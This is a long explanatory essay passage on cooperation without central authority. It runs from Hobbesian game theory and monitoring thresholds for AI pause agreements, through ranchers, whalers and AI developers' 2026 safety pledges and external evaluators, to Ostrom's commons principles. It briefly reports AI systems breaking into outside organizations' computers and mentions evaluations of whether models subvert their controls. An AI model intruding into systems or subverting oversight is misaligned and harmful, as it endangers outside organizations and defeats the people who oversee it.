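Commentators disagree about which game Hobbes described. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes’s Leviathan*, lists the political theorist Michael Taylor among those who see a prisoner's dilemma, in which people would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live at peace with him. According to Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, Jean Hampton found the same structure in the social contract, which would make the contract irrational to keep. Gregory Kavka separated "dominators", who enjoy conquest for its own sake, from "moderates", who only want to be safe. *Why We Can’t All Just Get Along* (2002) assigns the prisoner's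 dilemma to dominators and the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, to moderates. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009) argues for the stag hunt alone. Eggers adds a case that neither game covers, in which two people want the same indivisible thing and mutual restraint is not an option.

The mixed reading fits Hobbes's text best. His moderates would gladly live in peace, but they cannot tell which strangers are dominators. On the figures above, a moderate who risks death if caught off guard should strike first once more than about 8 per cent of strangers are dominators.

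### What retaliation can achieve

In *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), Taylor argued that people in a prisoner's dilemma who meet repeatedly can cooperate without a state by making their cooperation conditional on each other's.

The simplest conditional strategy is permanent retaliation. Each side holds back until the other presses ahead once, then presses ahead for ever. The discount factor, *d*, is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower when players are impatient or the relationship may end. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the next round won't happen, *d* is at most 0.9.

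A player who always holds back, against a rival who does the same, receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − *d*) today. A player who cheats receives T once and P from then on, worth T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, *d* must be at least 0.5, so even fairly impatient players can keep the bargain. They may not, however, because two players who each expect the other to cheat will both go on cheating.

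This condition omits S, the victim's payoff, because it compares only the options of the side considering cheating. A bargain could therefore satisfy the condition and still be a poor one for a state that could not survive a single betrayal.

### Cheating that may go unseen

The formula assumes that cheating is always visible. Suppose instead that the rival detects it with probability *q* in any round, and retaliates from the next round on. The cheater gains T − R at once. With probability *q* he then loses R − P in every later round, a loss worth *d*(R − P)/(1 − *d*) today. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires

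*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(T − R) / (*d*(R − P)).

If R = 3, P = 1, *d* = 0.9 and T = 5, a detection chance of about 11 per cent is enough to deter defection. Monitoring can be poor because the punishment lasts so long.

Now let T = 30, to represent a decisive advantage in AI. The required chance of detection is then 1.5, which is impossible, so no amount of monitoring suffices. At this level of patience, even certain detection fails to deter cheating once T is above 21. More patience would help. With *d* at 0.95, a detection chance of about 71 per cent would deter cheating for a prize of 30. But *d* also reflects how likely the relationship is to continue, and a decisive advantage could end the relationship.

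The result for T = 30 assumes that the cheater collects the whole prize before anyone reacts. A real breakout in AI might take months, and a rival who noticed early could resume its own work and spoil the prize. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a joint pause between two countries in this way. A cheater gets T if undiscovered, but only P, the payoff of an open race, if the rival finds out in time. Cheating then brings no gain if the chance of timely discovery is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as before but now a probability. With Gan's illustrative payoffs of 3.2, 2.5 and 1 for T, R and P, this threshold is 32 per cent. With T = 30, R = 3 and P = 1, it is 93 per cent, which would be hard to meet but no longer impossible.

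This kind of deterrence is weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheats despite a 32 per cent chance of discovery still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. If the harm is irreversible, the parties would want to know how often a breakout would succeed, as well as whether a country could expect to gain from one.

The time for a response also shrinks. Both countries keep adding computing power during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. In Gan's example, a trailing country that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but after two years of honest pausing it needs only 5.74. Cheating therefore has to be detected sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive, until it costs more than the pause is worth to the parties. That happens after 18.9 months in the example, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs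 twice as much, the pause never starts. A five-year pause, such as the one the AI Futures Project proposes, would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

These dates come from invented payoffs. The model also assumes that even a temporary lead is decisive and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. But whatever the numbers, anything that shortens the time between cheating and winning makes deterrence harder.

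### Where retaliation fails

If a successful cheater left its victim unable to retaliate, it could collect T in every later round. Cheating would then beat restraint however patient the players were, because T is greater than R. A decisive AI advantage could have this effect, so the parties would have to stop the breakout before it succeeded, for instance by threatening to sabotage the project.

The victim must also want to retaliate. Under a pact on dangerous AI, retaliating means resuming the race, which endangers the retaliator too. In Gan's example, an open race has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. A country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by staying paused, so its threat to restart is credible. If the chance of catastrophe were 60 per cent, restarting would be worth only 0.4, so the country would do better to stay paused, and its rival would know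 it. A high enough risk of catastrophe can therefore stop the threat from being credible, even though that risk is also what makes a pact attractive.

Cooperation also breaks down if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both sides cheat in it. Restraint in the round before then earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both sides cheat from the start. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, would be a one-time event that ends the game. But nobody knows when it will arrive, so they give it a fixed chance of arriving in each round.

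In an invented example of their model, reaching AGI first is worth 100 and reaching it second is worth 20. A country that accelerates alone has a 70 per cent chance of being first, against 50 per cent if both behave alike, so accelerating alone is worth an extra 16. If acceleration by either side also lowers both sides' payoffs by 10 because of the added risk, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated game with permanent retaliation, and ignoring profits along the way, a one-round head start is worth only 1.6 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. That is far less than the risk of the race that follows. Restraint holds until the chance of arrival in a single round passes 62.5 per cent.

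In this model, a pact becomes fragile only when AGI is very near, but a real pact could collapse much earlier. The model erases a country's head start at the end of each round, whereas a real country that accelerated its research for a year would still have the results the year after.

Reciprocity is also harder to sustain with more players. When there are only two parties, each knows whom to blame and whom to punish. With twenty, a party that answers one cheat by abandoning the pact also hurts the other eighteen, and each party may leave the punishment to somebody else. Laboratory experiments on shared resources have found that people sometimes pay to punish free riders, but self-interest alone gives them little reason to.

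Mistakes and false alarms are especially damaging under permanent retaliation, because one wrong accusation ends cooperation for good. In the example with T = 5, suppose that an honest player triggers retaliation in 5 per cent of rounds. The pact is now worth less to both sides, and cheating adds less to the risk of punishment, so the required detection chance rises from 11 to about 21 per cent. With more forgiving strategies, players can recover from a misunderstanding. Tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move, punishes for only one round at a time, although two players who use it can fall into alternating retaliation after a single error. Some strategies also let an occasional offence go unpunished, which is sensible between trading partners but much less so when a single overlooked offence could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

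### Punishment by third parties

Hobbes gives a version of the argument from reciprocity in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he answers the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that someone known to break his word can join a group for mutual defence only if its members misjudge him, and that nobody survives long alone. In this argument, the punishment comes from others who refuse to ally with the cheat, rather than from the person he cheated.

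Economists call this community enforcement. Michihiro Kandori, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), showed how it can arise among self-interested people who keep changing partners, so that no victim can count on meeting the offender again. In one of his results, members know only what has happened to them. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating later partners, who do the same, and the cheating spreads until it harms the original offender. Fear of this can keep people honest if they are patient and the community is small enough, but one mistake can end cooperation throughout the community.

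In Kandori's other result, each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes in a known way when its holder cheats. A new partner can check the label and punish the cheater while knowing far less about the past. Trading and ranching communities have used gossip and reputation for much the same purpose.

Community enforcement can work even when the victim is too weak to retaliate, which matters for AI. If a frontier developer broke a safety pact, inspectors could identify it as the violator, and chip suppliers, customers and foreign governments could all refuse to deal with it. But these outsiders would have to accept losing a valuable partner, and they would have to be safe from the developer themselves. A developer with a decisive advantage could coerce them along with its victim, so the threat of refusal works best earlier, while the developer still depends on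 others.

### Whether the race is a trust dilemma

If T is below R, retaliation matters far less. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that T is below R in a race to superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call such a race a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. One argument against racing starts from the same assumptions. On those assumptions, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Only a very rapid jump in capability could produce such a lead, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army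 would be ruinous. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who command it could overpower their own country's institutions. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. By the stag hunt formula, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. They therefore argue that verification need not be close to perfect. They also expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide because it would need huge data centres, though they concede this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

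The conclusion depends heavily on racing alone being worth 2. If it were worth 9, the required confidence would be 50 per cent, and above 10 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Another of their examples is less encouraging. The United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure of China's restraint. The example leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home, and if these raised the total danger of racing to 40 per cent, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. How reliable verification has to be therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own project is.

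*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses one threshold to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Let winning be worth W, catastrophe −D, and a world in which nobody builds zero. Building alone beats joint restraint only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D). A 10 per cent risk is enough to make the game a stag hunt if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 50 per cent risk is enough if the two are equal in size. Fear of losing to a rival raises the confidence that each side needs in the other, but it does not affect which game they are playing. One reader objected that leaders might value victory enormously, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

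Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put a similar comparison into a fuller model. Two states each choose once, either to race, with a 15 per cent chance of losing control if they win, or to pause, which is safe but slower. A safe win is worth 1, and loss of control costs both states C. Take two evenly matched states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and little uncertainty about the technology. The model's formulas then give these results:

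- If C is below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause is stable, but so is a race, and the states face a problem of trust.
- Above about 8.9, each state does best to pause even if the other races.

When one rival is ahead, the other may not reciprocate its restraint. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this scenario "Subversion". They also expect that adding more states would narrow the conditions for a moratorium.

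In this model, one state still wins after a joint "pause", but does so safely, so an evenly matched state that pauses keeps a 50% chance of winning. If a joint pause instead meant that nobody ever built superintelligence, and was worth no more than losing, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. Self-interest can therefore sustain a careful joint slowdown more easily than a permanent ban.

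Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite opinion polls, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit the same year. These show growing concern, but they don't show that governments think losing control would be several times worse than losing the race. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, presents the model to general readers and concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do more good than harm. If so, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to pause needs to be backed by a penalty for breaking it.

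## Informal norms in close-knit groups

Penalties from outside the courts can also make a promise worth keeping. Much of the best-known evidence for this comes from ranch country in northern California, where Robert Ellickson, an American law professor, studied how neighbours dealt with one another's stray animals. He published the study as *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986) and expanded it into a book, *Order without Law* (1991). He argued that people often keep order through informal norms, rules that no authority enacted and that neighbours enforce on each other.

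### Stray cattle in Shasta County

Shasta County was a good place to test whether the law mattered, because its rule on stray cattle varied from place to place. On "open range", a cattle owner generally owed nothing for damage his animals did by accident on unfenced land. On "closed range", he owed for all of it, however careful he had been. The county's supervisors had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945. Using the example of a rancher and a farmer, the economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, such a switch would not change herds or fences, because the two would bargain their way back to the most profitable arrangement. Ellickson found that the switch did not affect how neighbours settled their disputes, but this was because they ignored their legal rights rather than bargaining over them.

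He conducted 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners in and around an area where the range had closed in 1973, and most of the others were with judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and officials. He checked what people told him against court files and aerial photographs. He did not pick the landowners at random and thought cooperative people were over-represented, so his account may make the county look more neighbourly than it was.

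Many residents were wrong about the law. Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived on, but he met nobody, lawyers included, with a complete working knowledge of the rules. On open range, an owner has to pay if he deliberately put his animals on someone else's land or if they broke through a fence that met the legal standard, but ranchers believed he never has to. Lawyers and adjusters generally thought, wrongly, that an owner on closed range pays only if he was careless.

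Residents instead followed a norm that an owner is responsible for his animals wherever they stray. The victim telephones, the owner collects the animals and apologizes, and the victim absorbs any small loss. Ranchers fed other people's strays for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps 10 to 100 dollars an animal, and virtually never asked for the money. They could be generous because neighbours also shared water, fence repairs and a volunteer fire department, and expected to keep doing so for years. Each neighbour kept a rough mental account, in which a debt over cattle could cancel a debt over water. One man lost six or seven tons of hay to the herd of a large rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He declined Ellis's offer of replacement hay from Ellis's barn, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

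When someone let the account run too far out of balance, neighbours started with gossip. If that failed, a victim might drive the animals to a place where they were hard to retrieve, or threaten to kill them. Six landowners volunteered that they had made this threat, and Ellickson learned of two people who had actually shot trespassing cattle, which is a crime in California. Residents regarded a complaint to a county official as a more serious step, followed by a claim for money and finally a lawsuit. In most years nobody in the county sued over stray livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall a single rancher's claim for trespass damage in twenty years.

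The informal penalties restrained people who cared about their standing, but Ellis, the worst offender, did not care about his. He ignored gossip, and he ignored his neighbours' complaints to the county cattlemen's association, whose opinion they had expected a big rancher to value. One resident said that others had started stealing his cattle. When a county supervisor threatened to close the range unless he built three miles of fence, Ellis built it. The trouble ended only when his finances collapsed, his banks seized the herd, and he left the county.

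The supervisor's threat also shows that the law always played some part. Cattlemen feared a closure because they believed it would weaken their position if a motorist hit one of their animals. *Your Book Review Order Without Law*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that ranchers were persistently wrong about range law, but that those who could not afford fences gave up their grazing leases when an area closed. *Beastly Neighbors*, a law review essay on the book, notes that Ellickson himself suggests in places that law influences informal order. Shasta County is therefore good evidence that neighbours can settle everyday disputes without courts, but weaker evidence that they could do so without a state.

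### Which groups develop such norms

Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, generalized these findings into the hypothesis that members of a close-knit group tend to develop, "for the ordinary run of problems", norms that maximize their joint wealth. More exactly, the norms minimize the cost of reaching and enforcing agreements plus the value of the opportunities for gain that members miss. He calls a group close-knit when its members' continuing relationships give each of them enough power and information to exercise informal control over the others.

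The hypothesis has limits that matter for dangerous AI. It applies to ordinary problems, which come up often enough for people to learn from them, and it counts only members' wealth. It also starts from a group that is already close-knit, so it does not explain how strangers or rivals might form such a group.

### Diamond dealers, medieval traders and pirates

In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein used interviews and club rules to study New York's diamond trade. Dealers routinely gave each other valuable stones on credit, based on a spoken promise. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. If a dealer refused to pay an award, the club could expel him and post his name in diamond exchanges around the world, which would ruin him in a business that depended on trust. Many dealers also came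 from the same Orthodox Jewish communities, so a cheat risked his family's social standing as well.

This system was more formal than Shasta County's. The club had written rules and controlled who could join, and a dealer who won an award could ask a New York court to enforce it. Bernstein's case shows that a trade association can do much of a court's work, but the state still protected the club's members from robbery.

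The economist Avner Greif studied an earlier period, when merchants had less help from states. His 1989 and 1993 articles used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to study the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean. A merchant had to entrust goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily cheat him. Greif argued that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired only one another and refused to deal with anyone who had cheated a member. In one of his cases, traders accused a man in Jerusalem of embezzlement, and merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him until he paid compensation.

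Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account in 2012. They argued that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition punishing a cheat collectively, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Greif replied the same year that they had misread the sources and that lawsuits were marginal. The dispute is hard to settle because the letters are fragmentary, and a merchant who threatened to ruin a man's name may also have been preparing to sue him. At the least, the dispute makes the Maghribis an unreliable example of trade that worked without courts.

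Pirates are a clearer case because they could hardly take their disputes to court. The economist Peter Leeson's *An-arrgh-chy* (2007) describes how early eighteenth-century crews agreed on written articles that fixed each man's share of the plunder and banned theft and fighting on board. They elected their captain and could depose him. A separately elected quartermaster handed out provisions and punishments, which kept the captain from abusing his power. These arrangements kept order among dozens of violent men, which made them better at robbing other people. Leeson relied on a few surviving sets of articles, trial records, and accounts by captives and contemporaries, including a popular history of 1724 whose authorship scholars still dispute.

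### Whalers and the whales

Ellickson's own study of whaling shows the same problem in a lawful trade. Whalers hunted in every ocean, but they were a close-knit community. In 1857, half of America's whaling ships belonged to one port, New Bedford. Ships that met at sea would stop for a "gam", a visit of several hours in which the officers exchanged news, so a captain who behaved badly could expect to hear about it at home. Whalers had good reason to fight over a whale, since a single one could bring in more than 2,000 dollars, about three times what an American family earned in a year.

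According to Ellickson, whalers developed rules of ownership that suited the species they hunted. Off Greenland, British crews hunted right whales, which are slow and docile. A whale belonged to the boat whose line held it, and if it broke free anyone could take it. Sperm whales dive deep, fight hard and travel in schools, and crews who hunted them often lost their lines or had to cut them. American whalers hunting sperm whales tended to adopt a different rule, under which whoever harpooned a whale first had a claim to it for as long as he kept up the chase. Around the Galápagos, a crew that had attached a float to a sperm whale shared it equally with whoever caught it. The first ship to find a school could then mark many whales quickly and leave others to catch them.

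These rules rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and gave the crews fairly little to argue about. American whalers seem to have settled ownership without their country's courts for more than a century. The first reported American cases concerned whales caught in the 1850s. By then the industry had begun to decline, and Ellickson suspects that some captains cheated because they expected their dealings with one another to end soon. In two of the five reported cases, both sides sailed from the same port, New Bedford.

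Critics have questioned how tidy the rules were. Deal (2011), in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, argues that a court misunderstood whaling practice in one of those cases, and that scholars then took its mistake for proof of a single standard. He says whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, settled disputes case by case and by common sense. He disputes that they had uniform rules but accepts that they settled disputes peacefully, and he gives their close-knit community part of the credit. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* reports a laboratory test in which different kinds of prey did not produce different rules of capture on their own, and something about the members of the community also mattered. Ellickson himself concedes that explanations after the fact can be too neat.

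None of the whalers' rules limited how many whales anyone killed. Crews depleted one fishery after another and sailed to ever more remote seas to find new ones. Ellickson offers two explanations. A workable quota would have required knowledge of how whales breed and a way to monitor catches across the world, and he thinks a formal organization would have met these needs better than informal pressure could. The New Englanders may also have profited from killing whales quickly, because they feared competition from newcomers in the American South, Japan or elsewhere, whom their gossip could not reach.

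A group's norms can be efficient for its members but very harmful to others. Suppose that restraint would cost the members *C* and prevent harm worth *H*, and that a share *s* of the harm would fall on them. A norm of restraint makes the members better off only if *sH* is greater than *C*, whereas everyone together gains whenever *H* is greater than *C*. If members would bear 1 per cent of the harm, the norm benefits them only when the harm is more than 100 times the cost of avoiding it. Fear of newcomers gives members even less reason for restraint, since another crew may catch the whale they spare.

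### Frontier developers as a close-knit group

Frontier developers meet some of Ellickson's conditions. There are only a few such developers, and several of the leading ones have offices near one another in California. Researchers move between firms, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. News of bad conduct therefore spreads, and it can hurt a firm that recruits from the same small pool of people. Developers in China are much less exposed to that gossip, as the Japanese whalers would have been to Nantucket's, and a group that catches up later may not care about it at all.

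Developers have a much harder time than ranchers seeing what their neighbours are doing. A rancher knows when a cow is in his field, but a dangerous training run happens inside a data centre, where rivals may not learn of it until after an accident. The firms also have a commercial reason for secrecy. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, cites a source as saying that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

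Penalties are another weak point. A rancher can shoot one cow without destroying his neighbour's livelihood, but a developer has few moderate penalties against a reckless rival. It can criticize the rival or hire away its staff. Developers that jointly refused to deal with the rival could be sued under American antitrust law. A developer that responded by speeding up its own work would endanger itself too. The suppliers, customers and governments with better leverage are outside the group.

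The whalers' norms also weakened when captains expected to stop dealing with one another, and the prospect of a decisive lead could weaken AI developers' norms in the same way.

A catastrophe would harm AI developers too, so in this respect they have a stronger incentive than pirates did to restrain themselves. But most of the victims would be outsiders, and a firm that expects a rival to build the same system anyway may see little benefit in holding back. Developers' norms might also settle only quarrels over staff and credit, much as whalers' norms settled quarrels over carcasses, and do nothing to slow the industry as a whole.

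People in Shasta County could also learn from small losses. Frontier developers have had some warnings of that kind. In 2026, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems broke into outside organizations' computers, and several of the promises discussed below came afterward.

### What the developers promised and what they kept

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models, shows how a firm can withdraw a promise that no one else can enforce. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the firm lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the firm would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change can be defended on the grounds that a careful developer that stops alone may merely hand the lead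 to a careless one, but a whaler who expects newcomers to take whatever he spares could use the same reasoning to keep hunting.

The firms did pause later that year, after the break-ins. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader halt, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The firms must have given something up by pausing, so the pauses count against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. But each firm was responding to failures in its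 own systems and decided for itself when to start again, so the pauses are little evidence of whether developers can restrain one another.

Peer pressure is easier to see in the promises about evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent experts work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly said he would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising "employee-like access". These experts could give the group some of the visibility it lacks. Later that month, both companies and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that this oversight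 is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Reuters reported that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, although model architecture and customer data remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to them in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

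Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights, and one has a conflict of interest. Accenture, a consulting firm, is to evaluate Anthropic's models for a fee and already runs a joint business group with the company. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

OpenAI's version came a month later and was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour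 such as deception. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

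Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the voluntary programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge, though he thought it plausibly met the accord. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI itself linked the assessments to its commitments under the accord. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI seemed to have kept its promise under the accord, which was vaguer and so easier to keep, but to have fallen short of Altman's pledge.

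Employees could tell evaluators things that are not in documents, but they may be afraid to. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not show who is right. The suspicion alone could still discourage staff from talking to evaluators.

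One of Apollo's terms partly compensates for these restrictions by letting it say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what it learns from conversations with employees, unless it can establish the information independently. If Apollo disclosed a refusal, rivals, recruits and customers could hold it against OpenAI.

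## Polycentric governance of shared resources

The whales that New England's crews depleted were a common-pool resource, as are fisheries, forests and pastures. It is hard to keep users out of such a resource, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, spent much of her career studying cases in which the users protected the resource themselves, although many writers have thought that only private ownership or a government can do so. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for that work.

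### Hardin's pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the pessimistic case in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole profit from it, but everybody shares the damage from overgrazing, so each herder keeps adding animals until the grass is gone. A decade later Hardin wrote that, to avoid ruin in a crowded world, people must answer to a coercive force outside themselves, which he called "a 'Leviathan'" after Hobbes.

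Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, modelled a shared pasture as a prisoner's dilemma between two herders. If each herder grazes only half the animals the meadow can support, each makes 10. If both graze as many as they like, each makes 0. A herder who overgrazes alone makes 11 and leaves the other with −1. If a government fines overgrazers 2, overgrazing earns 9 against a restrained neighbour and −2 against one who overgrazes, so restraint is better in both cases.

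The remedy works only if the government knows who overgrazed. Suppose it fines a guilty herder with probability *y* and an innocent one with probability *x*. A herder does better by showing restraint only if *y* exceeds *x* by more than 0.5. An agency that catches 70 per cent of the guilty but also fines 30 per cent of the innocent leaves the herders in a prisoner's dilemma, and the fines make them poorer. A single controller of AI would face the same problem, because it could have a monopoly of force and still not know which laboratories are breaking the rules.

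Ostrom's main objection was that Hardin assumed his herders could not change their situation. The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot coordinate because the police keep them apart, but neighbours who share a mountain pasture can talk, agree on rules and watch one another.

### How Törbel kept its pastures

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied it, and Ostrom used his work as her first long case. The villagers own their grainfields, gardens and hay meadows privately but hold the high summer pastures and the forests in common. The village founded an association in 1483 to regulate the common land, and a rule of 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. Winter hay comes mostly from a family's own meadows, so the rule ties the family's share of the pasture largely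 to the size of those meadows, which neighbours can see and the family cannot quickly increase.

Enforcement takes little effort. Herdsmen take all the cows up together and count them immediately, because the count decides how much of the summer's cheese each family will get. The official who fined people for exceeding their quota kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce it. For timber, a forester marks the trees, and teams of households cut them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles. The households then draw lots for the piles, so nobody gains by making one pile larger than the rest.

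Törbel also restricted who could use its commons. A foreigner who bought land there gained no right to the common pasture, and in other Swiss villages poorer residents without full membership had little or no access. Late marriage and emigration held down the number of people who depended on the land.

Törbel is not unusual in Switzerland, where commoners' organizations have managed pastures and forests for several centuries, according to Haller and colleagues. Ostrom found few reports of overgrazing in the Swiss Alps. Some of the exceptions were places where several villages shared one pasture without a common set of rules. AI developers under different governments are in a position closer to that of these villages than to Törbel's.

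### The eight design principles

Ostrom and her colleagues first looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common. They found hundreds of rules but no such pattern. The long-lived cases instead shared more general features, which she called design principles, although the herders and irrigators had not designed their rules with these principles in mind.

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Users can then spot an intruder, and those who hold back know that strangers will not take what they leave.
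2. **Fit with local conditions.** The rules suit the place, and those who take more also contribute more. People are likelier to obey rules that they think fair.
3. **Collective choice.** Most of the people whom the rules bind can help to change them. Someone who finds the rules too costly and has no say in them may simply start to cheat.
4. **Monitoring.** The users watch one another, or they appoint monitors who answer to them. Few systems survive long without this, because even people who like a rule are sometimes tempted to break it.
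5. **Graduated sanctions.** A first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones. The small penalty tells everyone that somebody noticed, without turning a lapse into a feud.
6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** Users can quickly decide what a vague rule means, before each of them reads it in his own favour.
7. **A recognized right to organize.** The government does not overturn the users' rules, so someone who dislikes them cannot easily get officials to undo them.
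8. **Nested layers.** Where the resource belongs to a larger system, small groups handle daily matters and larger bodies deal with the harm that one group does to another.

The fifth principle is very different from the permanent retaliation described by game theorists. Ostrom's team found no community that permanently abandoned cooperation after a single breach.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of the principles in 2010 and found them well supported, though they split three of them in two. An earlier version of the review covered more than a hundred studies, about two-thirds of which confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. It is hard to tell from such studies whether the principles made the systems robust. A village whose members already trust one another may find it easy both to set up monitoring and to spare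 its forest.

Ostrom (2002) reports in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* on Wai Fung Lam's analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by the government. After allowing for terrain, size and the number of farmers, Lam found that the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more food, although many of the government systems were better engineered.

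Ostrom thought that users would sometimes fail to organize. Each user compares the gain from new rules with the costs of agreeing on them, changing old habits and monitoring over the long run. New rules are feasible only if the gain exceeds the total cost for every member of some coalition large enough to adopt them. Users who see plenty of fish or grass have little reason to make the effort, so they tend to organize only after they notice serious scarcity. Sometimes the damage comes too fast for them to adapt.

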